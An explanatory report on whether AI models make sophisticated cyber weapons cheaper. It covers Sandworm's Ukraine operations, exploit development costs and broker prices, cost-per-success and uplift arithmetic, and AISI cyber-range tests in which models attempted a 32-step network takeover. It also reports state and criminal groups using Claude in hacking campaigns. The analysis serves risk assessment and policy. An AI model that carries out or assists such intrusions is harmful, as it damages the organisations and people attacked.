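# Do research-capable AI models make sophisticated cyber weapons cheaper to build for states and criminals?

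## What did it take to build a sophisticated cyber weapon before capable AI models?

Offensive cyber tools are software for breaking into, spying on or damaging other people's computers. Some are short programs that defeat the security of a single product. Others are large collections of programs that a government agency maintains for years, and journalists tend to reserve the phrase "cyber weapon" for these, especially the destructive ones. Stuxnet, the sabotage program that attacked Iran's nuclear programme and became public in 2010, is the standard example. Intelligence services and militaries use offensive cyber tools, and so do criminals, who mostly want money.

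Until recently, building a sophisticated cyber weapon took skilled people months or years. Some researchers, companies and security agencies now argue that research-capable AI models, meaning models that can plan, carry out and revise a long technical investigation with little help, have cut this to days. In that argument, "cheaper" can mean that an attacker works faster, hits more targets with the same staff, or produces tools that work more reliably and stay hidden longer. It can also mean that people who could never have taken part now can. Speed, scale, quality and participation are separate, and before capable models, improving one often made another worse.

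### From a flaw to an effect

All software contains mistakes. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research institute RAND, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, and far fewer after thorough review. Most bugs are a nuisance at worst. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about or has not fixed. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to do something the owner did not allow, such as running the attacker's own program. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit, because an attacker cannot reach the flaw or can do nothing useful with it.

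When an operation needs new tools, the team first searches for a vulnerability and then writes an exploit that uses it to get into the victim's system. These steps take different skills, and Ablon and Bogart heard of researchers who work in pairs, one finding flaws and the other exploiting them. To keep control of the system, the attacker also needs an implant, which is malicious software left on it. A team that wants to destroy something may also write a wiper, malicious software that erases data or disables machines. Somebody then has to test all of this, preferably on the same products and versions that the victim runs, because a tool that crashes a machine also alerts its owner. One exploit in the RAND data repeatedly worked in the laboratory but failed in real use.

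Once the weapon is built, the attacker has to get into the target's systems, which can be as simple as sending an email that fools an employee. Many operations, perhaps most, rely on vulnerabilities that the software maker fixed long ago but the victim never patched, so the attacker doesn't need to find a zero-day.

Once inside, the attacker has to learn the target before causing the intended effect. In an office network, this means finding out which machines matter and which accounts control them. In a power company, it means understanding an industrial control system well enough to make physical equipment malfunction on command. Industrial control systems are the computers that run equipment such as power grids and water plants. They vary from site to site, so an intruder who has mastered one may have a lot to relearn at the next.

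### Sandworm's preparation times

Sandworm is a state group, meaning a hacking team that works for a government or under its direction. It is part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and has operated since at least 2009. Government indictments link it to the GRU's Military Unit 74455. Ukraine has been its main target, and investigators there have had many incidents to analyze.

*The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 article by the security researcher Lennart Maschmeyer, measures how long five Russian cyber operations against Ukraine took, from the start of development to the end of the operation. It draws on forensic reports, leaked documents and interviews with 23 people. Maschmeyer attributes four of the operations to the GRU team Sandworm. Another GRU team probably carried out the fifth, the attack on the 2014 election.

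| Operation | Elapsed time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Systems down for up to 20 hours; the vote went ahead |
| Power grid, western Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power, for up to six hours |
| Power grid, Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months | Power back within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers out of action in Ukraine alone |
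| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 victims in four countries |

Public evidence allows a breakdown of the time spent preparing the first blackout. On 12 May 2014, Sandworm emailed employees of Ukrainian energy firms and gained access to the corporate systems when someone opened the attachment. Reaching the industrial control systems took about five more months. Maschmeyer attributes the remaining fourteen months to learning how to operate the equipment. To cause the blackout, the hackers entered commands by hand, using functions the control system already had.

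Writing code can therefore explain only part of the 19 months. We don't know how large a part, or how much of the last 14 months Sandworm spent studying rather than doing other work or waiting for a date. The delay was also risky for the attackers. All the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months before the blackout, but none acted on it, which Maschmeyer attributes mainly to luck.

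Maschmeyer counts the 31 months for the second blackout from the same May 2014 emails as the first, so the new work took about a year on top of the first operation. Sandworm used that year to learn more about substations and to write far more ambitious malware, which in theory could have damaged equipment and kept the power off for days. But an elementary addressing mistake meant that the receiving machines couldn't interpret many of the malware's commands, and the second blackout was shorter than the first despite having the longest preparation in the table.

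NotPetya, by contrast, was "technically simple", according to a Ukrainian security expert whom Maschmeyer interviewed. It was a wiper disguised as ransomware, the kind of malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, and Sandworm adapted it from existing malware known as "Green Petya". The group still spent the six months on more than coding. Between January and March 2017 it tested a way of spreading malware through suppliers on two financial institutions. By May it had broken into a Ukrainian maker of accounting software, which had not updated one of its servers since 2013. It first sent a lesser program to that company's customers, apparently as a trial, and then released NotPetya in June. NotPetya reached 65 countries, hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft, and cut Ukraine's economic output for the year by roughly half a per cent.

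BadRabbit, which shared most of NotPetya's code, struck in October 2017, four months after NotPetya. Sandworm had started developing it around September 2016, before starting on NotPetya, and Maschmeyer puts the development time at twelve months. This time the group also tried to control the spread and made the damage reversible, and the malware behaved as intended but achieved almost nothing.

From these cases Maschmeyer argues that attackers face a "trilemma" between speed, intensity of effect, and control: increasing one tends to reduce the others. Stuxnet, which took five years to develop, is at the slow end. Five operations by one country against one neighbour are weak evidence for a general law. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that Maschmeyer leaves out several key factors when he concludes that cyber operations have limited usefulness.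 Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, most sharply when the goal is important and urgent. They disagree about what states gain from cyber operations. The useful evidence on cost is narrower. Sandworm took longer to prepare when it wanted more precision, but its preparation time was a poor guide to how much harm it did.

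Maschmeyer's durations are in calendar months and do not include a headcount, so they also do not measure labour. A team of three and a team of thirty can both take nineteen months.

By 2022 Sandworm had become much quicker. In *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) describe an attack that the security firm Mandiant investigated for the victim. The hackers were inside the organisation's network by June 2022 and may have had access to the control system for up to three months. On 10 October they caused a power cut that coincided with missile strikes on several Ukrainian cities, including the victim's. Two days later they released data-wiping malware in the office network. In the Reuters report *Russian spies behind cyber attack on Ukraine power grid in 2022*, Pearson (2023) writes that Ukraine's security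 service confirmed Russian hackers had struck the facility, and that Russia is one of the few countries able to carry out such attacks.

Proska and colleagues never established how Sandworm first got in, but they estimate that the part of the attack aimed at the control system may have taken as little as two months to develop. The estimate rests on the timestamp of a single file, dated 23 September. If the timestamp is right, the group may have had the tool ready for up to three weeks before using it, perhaps because someone was waiting for the missiles. Using an AI model to write the tool in an afternoon would not have shortened that wait.

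Sandworm moved faster in 2022 because it did less. In 2015 and 2016 it had added further sabotage to each blackout, disabling backup power supplies and wiping control computers. In 2022 it sent unauthorised commands through software the victim already had installed and otherwise left the control system alone. The Record also reported that the tools were lighter and more generic than in earlier incidents. The more elaborate approach had again fallen short earlier that year, when Sandworm attacked a Ukrainian energy provider with an improved version of its 2016 malware and failed.

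Proska and colleagues link the change to the tempo of wartime operations. Their explanation does not involve AI, and the October attack came several weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A comparison of an AI-assisted project with "what Sandworm needed" could therefore use either the 2016 figure of 31 months or the 2022 figure of about two months. The 2022 figure covers only one stage of the work, but it is the fairer comparison for a claim about building tools.

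### What an exploit cost to make

Exploits are the best-documented component, thanks mainly to Ablon and Bogart. They obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group, which they call BUSBY, collected between 2002 and 2016. For 159 of these, the records include how long the exploit took to develop after someone found the vulnerability. The median was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, and 71 per cent took no more than a month. A tenth took over 90 days, and the slowest took 955.

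Developers sometimes shelved a vulnerability that was hard to exploit for months until a customer wanted it, so a long gap between finding a vulnerability and finishing the exploit did not always mean that the work itself took long. Some customers also asked for an exploit that would work on many versions of a product, which added time.

BUSBY's records do not cover the search for the vulnerability, so Ablon and Bogart asked six teams, companies and individuals in the business how long it takes. Their answers ranged from two weeks to three months and averaged about a month. Ablon and Bogart put the labour cost at just under $30,000 per exploit. A month of searching and 22 days of development come to about 37 working days, and a developer on $150,000 a year costs an employer about $210,000 with overheads, or roughly $805 per working day.

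That figure is a minimum because it leaves out test equipment and, more importantly, every search that found nothing. Another team said that each of its researchers delivers around four finished exploits a year. At the same salary and overheads, each exploit costs $52,500. The difference between the two figures roughly indicates how much time goes into dead ends and upkeep.

Exploits in the data lasted an average of 6.9 years (95 per cent confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years) from the discovery of the vulnerability until it became public. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed fewer than 6 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the collection. An agency that paid for a good collection could therefore use it for years, which lowered the cost of each operation.

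These development times are for experts, though. Someone who specialises in iPhones has the building blocks of earlier exploits to hand, so 22 days is a poor guide to how long a newcomer would take. The study's career records cover 21 developers over fourteen years, and those who produced more than one exploit had an average recorded career at BUSBY of about four and a half years. The data also stop in 2016 and come from a single group, so they cannot show how later improvements in phone and browser security affected development times.

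### What an exploit cost to buy

Governments without such people could go to brokers, who buy exploits from researchers and resell them. Ablon and Bogart reported in 2017 that most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000, some for up to $300,000, and that even complete iPhone exploits rarely reached a million. Brokers advertise far higher figures. *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad* (Reisinger, 2016) reports that the broker Zerodium raised its top offer for an iPhone exploit from $500,000 to $1.5 million in September 2016. Zerodium later offered $2 million for one that needs no action by the phone's owner. One explanation for that increase, given in Schneier's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, is that demand was growing and the phones were becoming harder to break into reliably. Crowdfense, a rival broker, offered up to $3 million in 2019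 and up to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.

Phone exploits cost far more than exploits for firewalls or routers. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compiles brokers' price lists as of early 2026. Crowdfense's 2024 programme offered $5 million to $7 million for a complete iPhone exploit, but at most $100,000 for an exploit for a Cisco or Fortinet corporate firewall. Home router exploits were listed at $50,000. TrendAI concludes that devices at the edge of a company's network are underpriced for the access they give, which makes them attractive to governments on a budget. TrendAI sells security products and runs its own programme to buy vulnerabilities, so it has a stake in the subject, but the prices come from the brokers' public lists.

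Advertised prices are a weak guide to what buyers actually pay. People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that sellers and brokers commonly exaggerate prices to anyone who might publish them. One criminal case gives evidence of actual payments. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty to Selling Stolen Trade Secrets to Russian Broker*. Prosecutors charged that he earned $1.3 million from the sales, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive accused of selling trade secrets to Russia*. That is about $160,000 per item, well within the 2017 range. The essay *What Is a Bug Worth?* contrasts the case with the maximum of $20 million advertised by Operation Zero, a Russian broker.

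The comparison is loose because a component may be less than a working exploit and a thief has little bargaining power. The $1.3 million figure may also be too low, since Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026) refers to payments in the millions. Lyngaas reports in *Former US defense contractor employee pleads guilty to selling hacking tools* that prosecutors put the employer's loss from the same eight items at $35 million, many times what the seller received for them.

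Ablon and Bogart attribute most of an exploit's price to scarcity and its value to the buyer, rather than to labour. They also judged that any serious attacker could already get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. If both points hold, a tool that halves the labour might save a maker $15,000 to $25,000 per exploit but leave the market price roughly unchanged, at least until enough new sellers appear.

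### What criminals could already buy or rent

Buyers with enough money could get a sophisticated cyber weapon without employing any exploit developers. A bill of sale that surfaced in 2022 shows the spyware company Intellexa selling a ready-made system for breaking into iPhones and Android phones for about €8 million. The price included a hundred infections, analysis of the stolen data and a year's warranty, according to Dark Reading's *Receipt for €8M iOS Zero-Day Sale Pops Up on Dark Web*. The document does not name the buyer.

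Criminals could also buy capabilities instead of building them, and for less money. Ransomware is largely rented out. Developers write and maintain the software, and "affiliates" carry out the break-ins and give the developers a share of each ransom. Other sellers offer working passwords or existing access to a company's network, and some sell off-the-shelf programs for stealing credentials. An affiliate can assemble an attack from these parts without knowing how to find a vulnerability or write an exploit. A person still has to move through the victim's network, decide what to lock and negotiate with the victim.

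Zero-days were also for sale. Ablon and Bogart put the black-market price of an exploit for Flash, a browser add-on then on most computers, at $30,000 to $50,000, less than governments usually paid. Some of the largest ransomware gangs in Russia had grown rich enough to buy in the market where governments buy, according to a US National Security Agency warning reported by CPO Magazine.

Most criminal gangs had little reason to build sophisticated weapons. According to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an affiliate is buying access and does not care whether it comes from a stolen password, an old vulnerability or a zero-day, so long as the outcome is the same. The essay is a slight source, but its logic fits what Ablon and Bogart found about attackers' reliance on known flaws. A gang that rents its ransomware and buys its way in does not have nineteen months of work for AI to save. AI could instead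 reduce the rent, the price of access and the hours its people spend inside the victim's network.

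## What does the claim that months become days assert, and how can the saving be calculated?

The claim that research-capable models cut the building of offensive cyber tools from months to days depends on four premises:

- Skilled labour is the main cost of offensive cyber tools.
- AI models can do that labour.
- Attackers can get the models.
- Defenders do not cancel the gain.

All four are matters of degree, and two people who reject the conclusion may be rejecting different premises.

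### How far the premises hold

The labour premise is most plausible for exploits. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* says that exploiting a vulnerability takes experts a great deal of time, and that only 5 to 6 per cent of discovered vulnerabilities have been exploited. A shortage of experts may be only part of the reason that share is so low. On Ablon and Bogart's figures, finding a vulnerability and writing the exploit took about 37 working days. A 30-fold speed-up would cut that to about a day and a quarter, so the claim that months become days is at least arithmetically reasonable for a single exploit. Labour explains less of the cost of a whole operation. Sandworm, for example, spent much of its preparation for the first blackout learning how the victims' equipment worked.

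Whether models can do the labour depends on how much supervision they need. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage. It wrote that, with the right setup, agents can "do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers". If they can do so without an expert in charge, there are far more possible attackers, but if an expert still has to catch the model's mistakes, the gains go to people who already have some skill.

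Just Security expects access restrictions to do little more than gain time. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. But Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A few months can still help if defenders use them to fix the flaws that the restricted model finds.

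The premise about defenders is the hardest to assess, because they can use AI too. Three prominent security figures think AI is finding bugs faster than anyone can fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has said that AI also helps software makers find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But even a quick fix doesn't protect customers until they install it, and Just Security puts the usual delay at weeks to months.

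Defenders could also shorten the useful life of attackers' exploits. The average exploit in Ablon and Bogart's study cost just under $30,000 in labour and lasted 6.9 years, or about $4,300 per year of use. Suppose AI cuts the labour to $3,000, but defenders with AI find each flaw after six months. The attacker would then pay $6,000 a year to keep a working exploit, which is more than before, even though each exploit costs a tenth as much.

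*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests why spending on defence might not deter attackers from investing in AI. In its model, an attacker's AI makes break-ins more likely whatever the defender does, and it also weakens the defender's AI. The more defence there is to weaken, the more the attacker gains from investing a little more. The paper derives this from assumptions about how attack and defence interact and uses no data on real attacks. The result concerns the attacker's incentive to invest, so it doesn't establish that attackers come out ahead.

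### Four meanings of "cheaper"

Someone who accepts all four premises still has to say whether the gain is in speed, scale, quality or participation. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike tried Artex, an AI-powered tool that probes websites for weaknesses, and found that it did a human tester's work at a scale and speed no human could manage. His test is evidence about speed and scale, but it doesn't show that Artex finds flaws a good tester would miss, or that a beginner could do much with what it finds. Meyers added that such tools still need weaknesses to exploit.

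In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, Koch (2026) uses "attack compression" to mean any reduction in the time, skill, cost or coordination that an attacker needs for a step of an intrusion. The term covers a phishing email written in a minute as well as a wiper written in a day, so an increase in attack compression need not mean that sophisticated weapons are cheaper to build. Koch expects that most criminals will not start discovering new flaws in operating systems, but that many may rent services that package AI-assisted techniques for them. More people could then carry out sophisticated attacks even if no more people could build the tools.

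### Advocates and doubters

Anthropic makes the broadest version of the claim in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on attackers it caught using Claude. It writes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. Its examples include a state espionage operator, several criminals, and a hacktivist using stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a company's model at the key owner's expense. Each sustained a campaign against multiple victims that Anthropic judges would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

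Nobody ran the same campaigns without AI, so that comparison rests on the investigators' experience. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones. However, the attackers in its cyber cases used ordinary Claude models rather than the more capable Mythos class, so the evidence does not depend on a model that few people can access.

Anthropic thinks commentators pay too much attention to exploits, and sees a greater danger in AI speeding up every stage of an attack. This claim is broader than "AI builds weapons in days", but weaker in one respect, because an individual could attack as many victims as a state agency without building anything that only a state agency could build before.

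Just Security makes the narrower argument about exploits. It says Mythos Preview stands out because the model can exploit vulnerabilities by itself, potentially within minutes or hours of discovering them. This could give many more governments and criminal groups access to high-end hacking. This is a forecast based on what one model can do, and it depends on other developers catching up or on the model leaking.

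The security technologist Bruce Schneier is more concerned with how many people can carry out attacks. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, published on Schneier on Security, he argues that computers have separated skill from ability. Script kiddies were already attacking systems with programs they didn't understand, and their numbers grew as ready-made tools spread. Schneier expects AI to have the same effect on a larger scale. He adds that people who spend years acquiring a dangerous skill usually absorb a professional code, but people who get the ability from a machine may not.

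Schneier's history supports a claim about who can attack more than one about who can build, since script kiddies relied on tools that skilled people had written. He also goes further than Just Security on access. He says small open models, especially in groups, are already as good as the leading companies' models, while Just Security describes a lag of months. He offers no measurements for this, and he accepts that all the models do better when skilled people use them.

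The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, published a sceptical reply, *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. It accepts that AI is making attacks faster, cheaper and more accessible, but argues that these are overwhelmingly attacks of a familiar kind. CrowdStrike counted 89 per cent more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, and most of them used existing methods. In 82 per cent of the intrusions detected in 2025, the attackers used no malware, and a cheaper implant is of little use to an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

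CSIS also disagrees with Anthropic about who benefits. Anthropic sees the gap with elite attackers narrowing even for individuals, while CSIS argues that mid-tier groups should benefit most. These groups, such as established ransomware gangs and North Korean state hackers, can check a model's output but used to lack staff. The most capable states already had the skills, and beginners often can't tell when a model has written bad code. For example, two ransomware families contain the same encryption flaws, which CSIS traces to templates from one AI tool.

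CSIS and Just Security disagree partly because they cover different periods. CSIS mostly describes what attackers did in 2025 and early 2026, and treats Mythos Preview as a laboratory result that few of them could use. Just Security discusses what happens over the next few years, once attackers can use it, so each could be right about its own period.

Government agencies have mostly agreed with CSIS on novelty. In November 2026 the NCSC said that AI was increasing attackers' speed, scale and persistence and reducing their costs. But the tools the AI agents were using offered typical attackers "no new capability" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts more speed, scale and efficiency toward much the same goals. This doesn't contradict Schneier. A hacking tool anyone can download is of little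 use to someone who can't operate it, so an agent that operates it could let new people carry out attacks without adding any new capability.

In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). The agencies were describing how long a risk assessment stays valid, not how long it takes to build a weapon.

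### How much time a faster model saves

Of the four meanings, speed is the easiest to calculate. If AI speeds up only the development of the tools, then:

Total time = (development time ÷ speed-up) + everything else

"Everything else" includes getting into the target's systems, learning how they work and waiting for the right moment. Computer scientists call the same arithmetic Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it speeds up.

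If a model makes development 30 times faster, the time it saves on a hypothetical 18-month operation depends almost entirely on how much of those 18 months went to development.

| Development before AI | Everything else | Total with AI | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 12.2 months | 1.5 times |
| 16 months | 2 months | 2.5 months | 7 times |
| 18 months | None | 0.6 months, or 18 days | 30 times |

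Even an infinitely fast model would cut the first total only to 12 months and the second only to 2. The share of the work that the model speeds up therefore matters more than whether the speed-up is 30-fold or 300-fold. The whole operation can take days only if the rest of the work does too.

The claim can still be true of one stage. Sandworm may have spent two months developing the control-system part of its 2022 attack. At 30 times the speed, that work would take two days, even if the rest of the operation took as long as before.

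The formula underestimates the saving if AI also speeds up the rest of the work, as Anthropic believes it does. Then each stage needs its own speed-up, and the total time is the sum of the resulting stage times. Some speed-ups may be below one, meaning the stage takes longer, for instance when people spend more time checking a model's work than they would have spent doing it. Stages can also overlap. If one person writes the tool while another spends a year studying the target, finishing the tool early doesn't bring the attack forward.

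The saving in labour can also be very different from the saving in calendar time. Suppose six people did the six months of development in the table's first row. Their work would shrink from 36 person-months to 1.2, a huge saving in wages, but the whole operation would finish only a third sooner. An attacker might also spend the saved time on more testing. The operation would then take as long as before but work better, which matters because Sandworm's more ambitious malware often failed.

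### What a success costs

Time and wages per attempt are only half of the cost, because many attempts fail. The expected cost of a success is:

Cost per success = cost of an attempt ÷ chance that it succeeds

If an attempt costs $1,000 and works one time in five, the attacker needs five attempts on average and pays $5,000 per success. This assumes that every attempt has the same cost and the same chance of working, regardless of earlier results. AI can lower the cost per success by making attempts cheaper or more likely to work. It can also raise that cost. If the price of an attempt drops to $100 but only one in a hundred works, a success costs $10,000 on average.

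Small tests give only rough estimates of the chance of success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. At those rates, if every attempt costs the same, a success would cost on average as much as five attempts with GPT-5.5 and fewer than two with Mythos Preview. But 2 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent, so a success with GPT-5.5 could take anywhere from fewer than two attempts to about 33 on average. Earlier models never completed the attack, so for them the tests set no upper limit on the cost of a success.

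Whether an attack is worth making also depends on the reward. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack is worth making if the benefit of a success, multiplied by the chance that the defender fails to block the attack, exceeds the cost of an attempt. If a success brings in $50,000 and an attempt costs $1,000, the defender has to block more than 98 per cent of attacks to make them unprofitable. If an attempt costs $100, the defender has to block more than 99.8 per cent. Cutting the cost of an attempt to a tenth therefore cuts the share of attacks the defender can miss to a tenth.

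That calculation suits criminals, who can usually move on to another victim after a failure. A state group that fails may lose its exploit, because the victim can discover it and tell the software maker. Suppose each failure costs the group a $50,000 exploit. With a one-in-five chance of success, it can expect four failures per success, which adds $200,000 to the $5,000 in the first example. Cutting the cost of an attempt from $1,000 to $100 reduces the total only from $205,000 to $200,500. Raising the chance of success to one in two would alone reduce it to $52,000. A group with a valuable exploit and one important target therefore gains more from reliability than from cheaper attempts, which matter most to attackers who lose little by failing.

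### What counts as uplift

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the difference between what an actor achieves with AI and what the same actor would achieve without it. Anthropic defines it as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI, and looks for it in speed, scale and "depth".

Attackers without AI usually have other options. A criminal can rent ransomware and buy a stolen password, for example, so only the improvement over those options counts as uplift. A model that writes a working exploit has shown a capability, but it provides no uplift to someone who could have bought an equally good exploit for less.

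AI companies' safety rules differ on whether to compare a model's effects with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues compare the cyber capability thresholds at which companies promise extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much more harm to expect than in a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's thresholds depend only on what a model can do. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

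The size of the uplift also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or as a difference. A beginner whose chance of success rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent has a tenfold uplift, but still fails 99 times in 100. An expert who goes from 50 to 75 per cent has only a 1.5-fold uplift, but gains 25 extra successes in every 100 attempts.

### A model of the added risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify uplift. It presents nine scenarios, using a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Amateurs send phishing emails. Low-level criminals steal data with purchased passwords or sell access to networks. More capable groups overload websites with traffic, or use ransomware against small companies in one scenario and large ones in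 another. Two scenarios cover the sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and the last covers espionage by a leading state.

Murray and colleagues left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference, so their results cannot show how often AI helps attackers in general.

Each scenario's expected damage per year, in dollars, is the product of four estimates: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances for all the steps the attack requires, so small improvements across many steps can add up. An attack with ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, succeeds 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds 35 per cent of the time. Perfecting only one of the original steps, such as writing the exploit,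 raises the attack's chance of success from 11 to 13 per cent.

The baseline figures, for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, come from past incidents and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked experts how each quantity would change if a model could solve a particular task from one of two tests of hacking ability. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached took part. The nine gave estimates, discussed them, and then estimated again. Because this process takes weeks or months, the researchers used it for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies.

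A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios by simulating five cybersecurity experts. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. In the scenario where a comparison was possible, the model's probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of actors were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total damage than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

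One of the model's outputs is volume uplift, the change in the total number of attacks:

Volume uplift = (attempts per actor × number of actors, with AI) ÷ (attempts per actor × number of actors, without AI)

Suppose 100 groups each attempt 10 attacks a year without AI, and 120 groups each attempt 15 with it. The volume uplift is 1,800 ÷ 1,000, or 1.8. It would also be 1.8 if 180 groups each attempted 10 attacks with AI. Because the ratio combines the number of groups with the number of attempts per group, we need both figures to tell whether existing attackers are busier or new ones have joined. A new group may also have rented all its tools rather than built any.

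Murray and colleagues found higher expected damage with the AI of October 2025 than in the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Volume rose most for amateur phishing and for data theft with purchased passwords. They found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Attempts per actor were never the main reason for a change, partly because the simulated experts thought more attacks would attract more police attention.

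In the espionage scenario, the number of attacks fell. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of that time would hinder elite operators and sometimes mislead them. They expected such operators to limit the problem, so they reduced their estimates only slightly. But because the four quantities are multiplied together, a 10 per cent fall in each would reduce expected damage by about a third.

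The rest of the explanation is statistical. Murray and colleagues expressed each estimate as a range and used its average. Their formula adds the minimum, the maximum and four times the most likely value, then divides by six. If a baseline estimate has a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a maximum of 15, the average is 4. The simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges. If the maximum is 3 instead of 15, the average falls to 2, even though the most likely value hasn't changed. The fall in espionage is therefore poor evidence that AI would make leading states attack less.

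Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the AI they treated as current is now well behind the best models. They assumed a model that solved 55 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, one of their two tests. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues were excluding Cybench from their work because the best models scored about 93 per cent.

Anterola and colleagues use a similar calculation, with illustrative values they chose themselves. They assume that AI increases the number of attacks and, for the three least capable of five levels of attacker, the chance that each attack succeeds. For the two most capable levels, which include states, they leave the chance of success unchanged, and at every level they hold the damage from a successful attack fixed. Their calculation therefore does not account for a state using AI to build a more reliable or more destructive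 weapon.

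## What do controlled tests show about the time and cost of offensive work?

The cost of a successful attack depends on the cost of each attempt and the chance that it works, and controlled tests can measure both. A tester builds a target, has a model attack it, and records how far the model gets and how much the attempt costs. The tester can repeat the attack or test a newer model on the same target, which nobody can do with a real intrusion.

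Many of the published results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. It uses two main kinds of test. In a "narrow" task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, which resembles the work of an exploit developer. In a cyber range, it has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network of many machines, much as an intruder would after getting into a real one.

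### The £65 attempt

One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. In March 2026 the NCSC estimated that this would take a specialist about 14 hours. AISI later estimated 20 hours.

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results of a 32-step test that the NCSC published in March 2026. The best model of early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps, and a full attempt cost about £65. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress. Opus 4.6 completed nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor from that time.

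The £65 cost of an attempt isn't directly comparable with two days of a specialist's wages, because the estimate assumes that the specialist finishes the attack, and Opus 4.6 never did. Its ten attempts cost about £650 in total and all failed. That result is compatible with a true success rate of anything from zero to about 31 per cent, so a success would have cost at least £210 on average. Half an attack is also worth less than half as much as a whole one, because an intruder who stalls at step 16 may have stolen some passwords but doesn't control the network.

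According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models did much worse in some phases than in others, struggling with reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and with managing several processes at once. A skilled attacker could perhaps have helped them past those points, and might have found £65 for half an attack good value, but the range measured only what the model did alone.

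Within weeks, Claude Mythos Preview completed the range, taking over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, matching the figure Anterola and colleagues list, and that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3, not the 2 they list. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without the developer's supervision. The joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), also gives figures for the leading American models.

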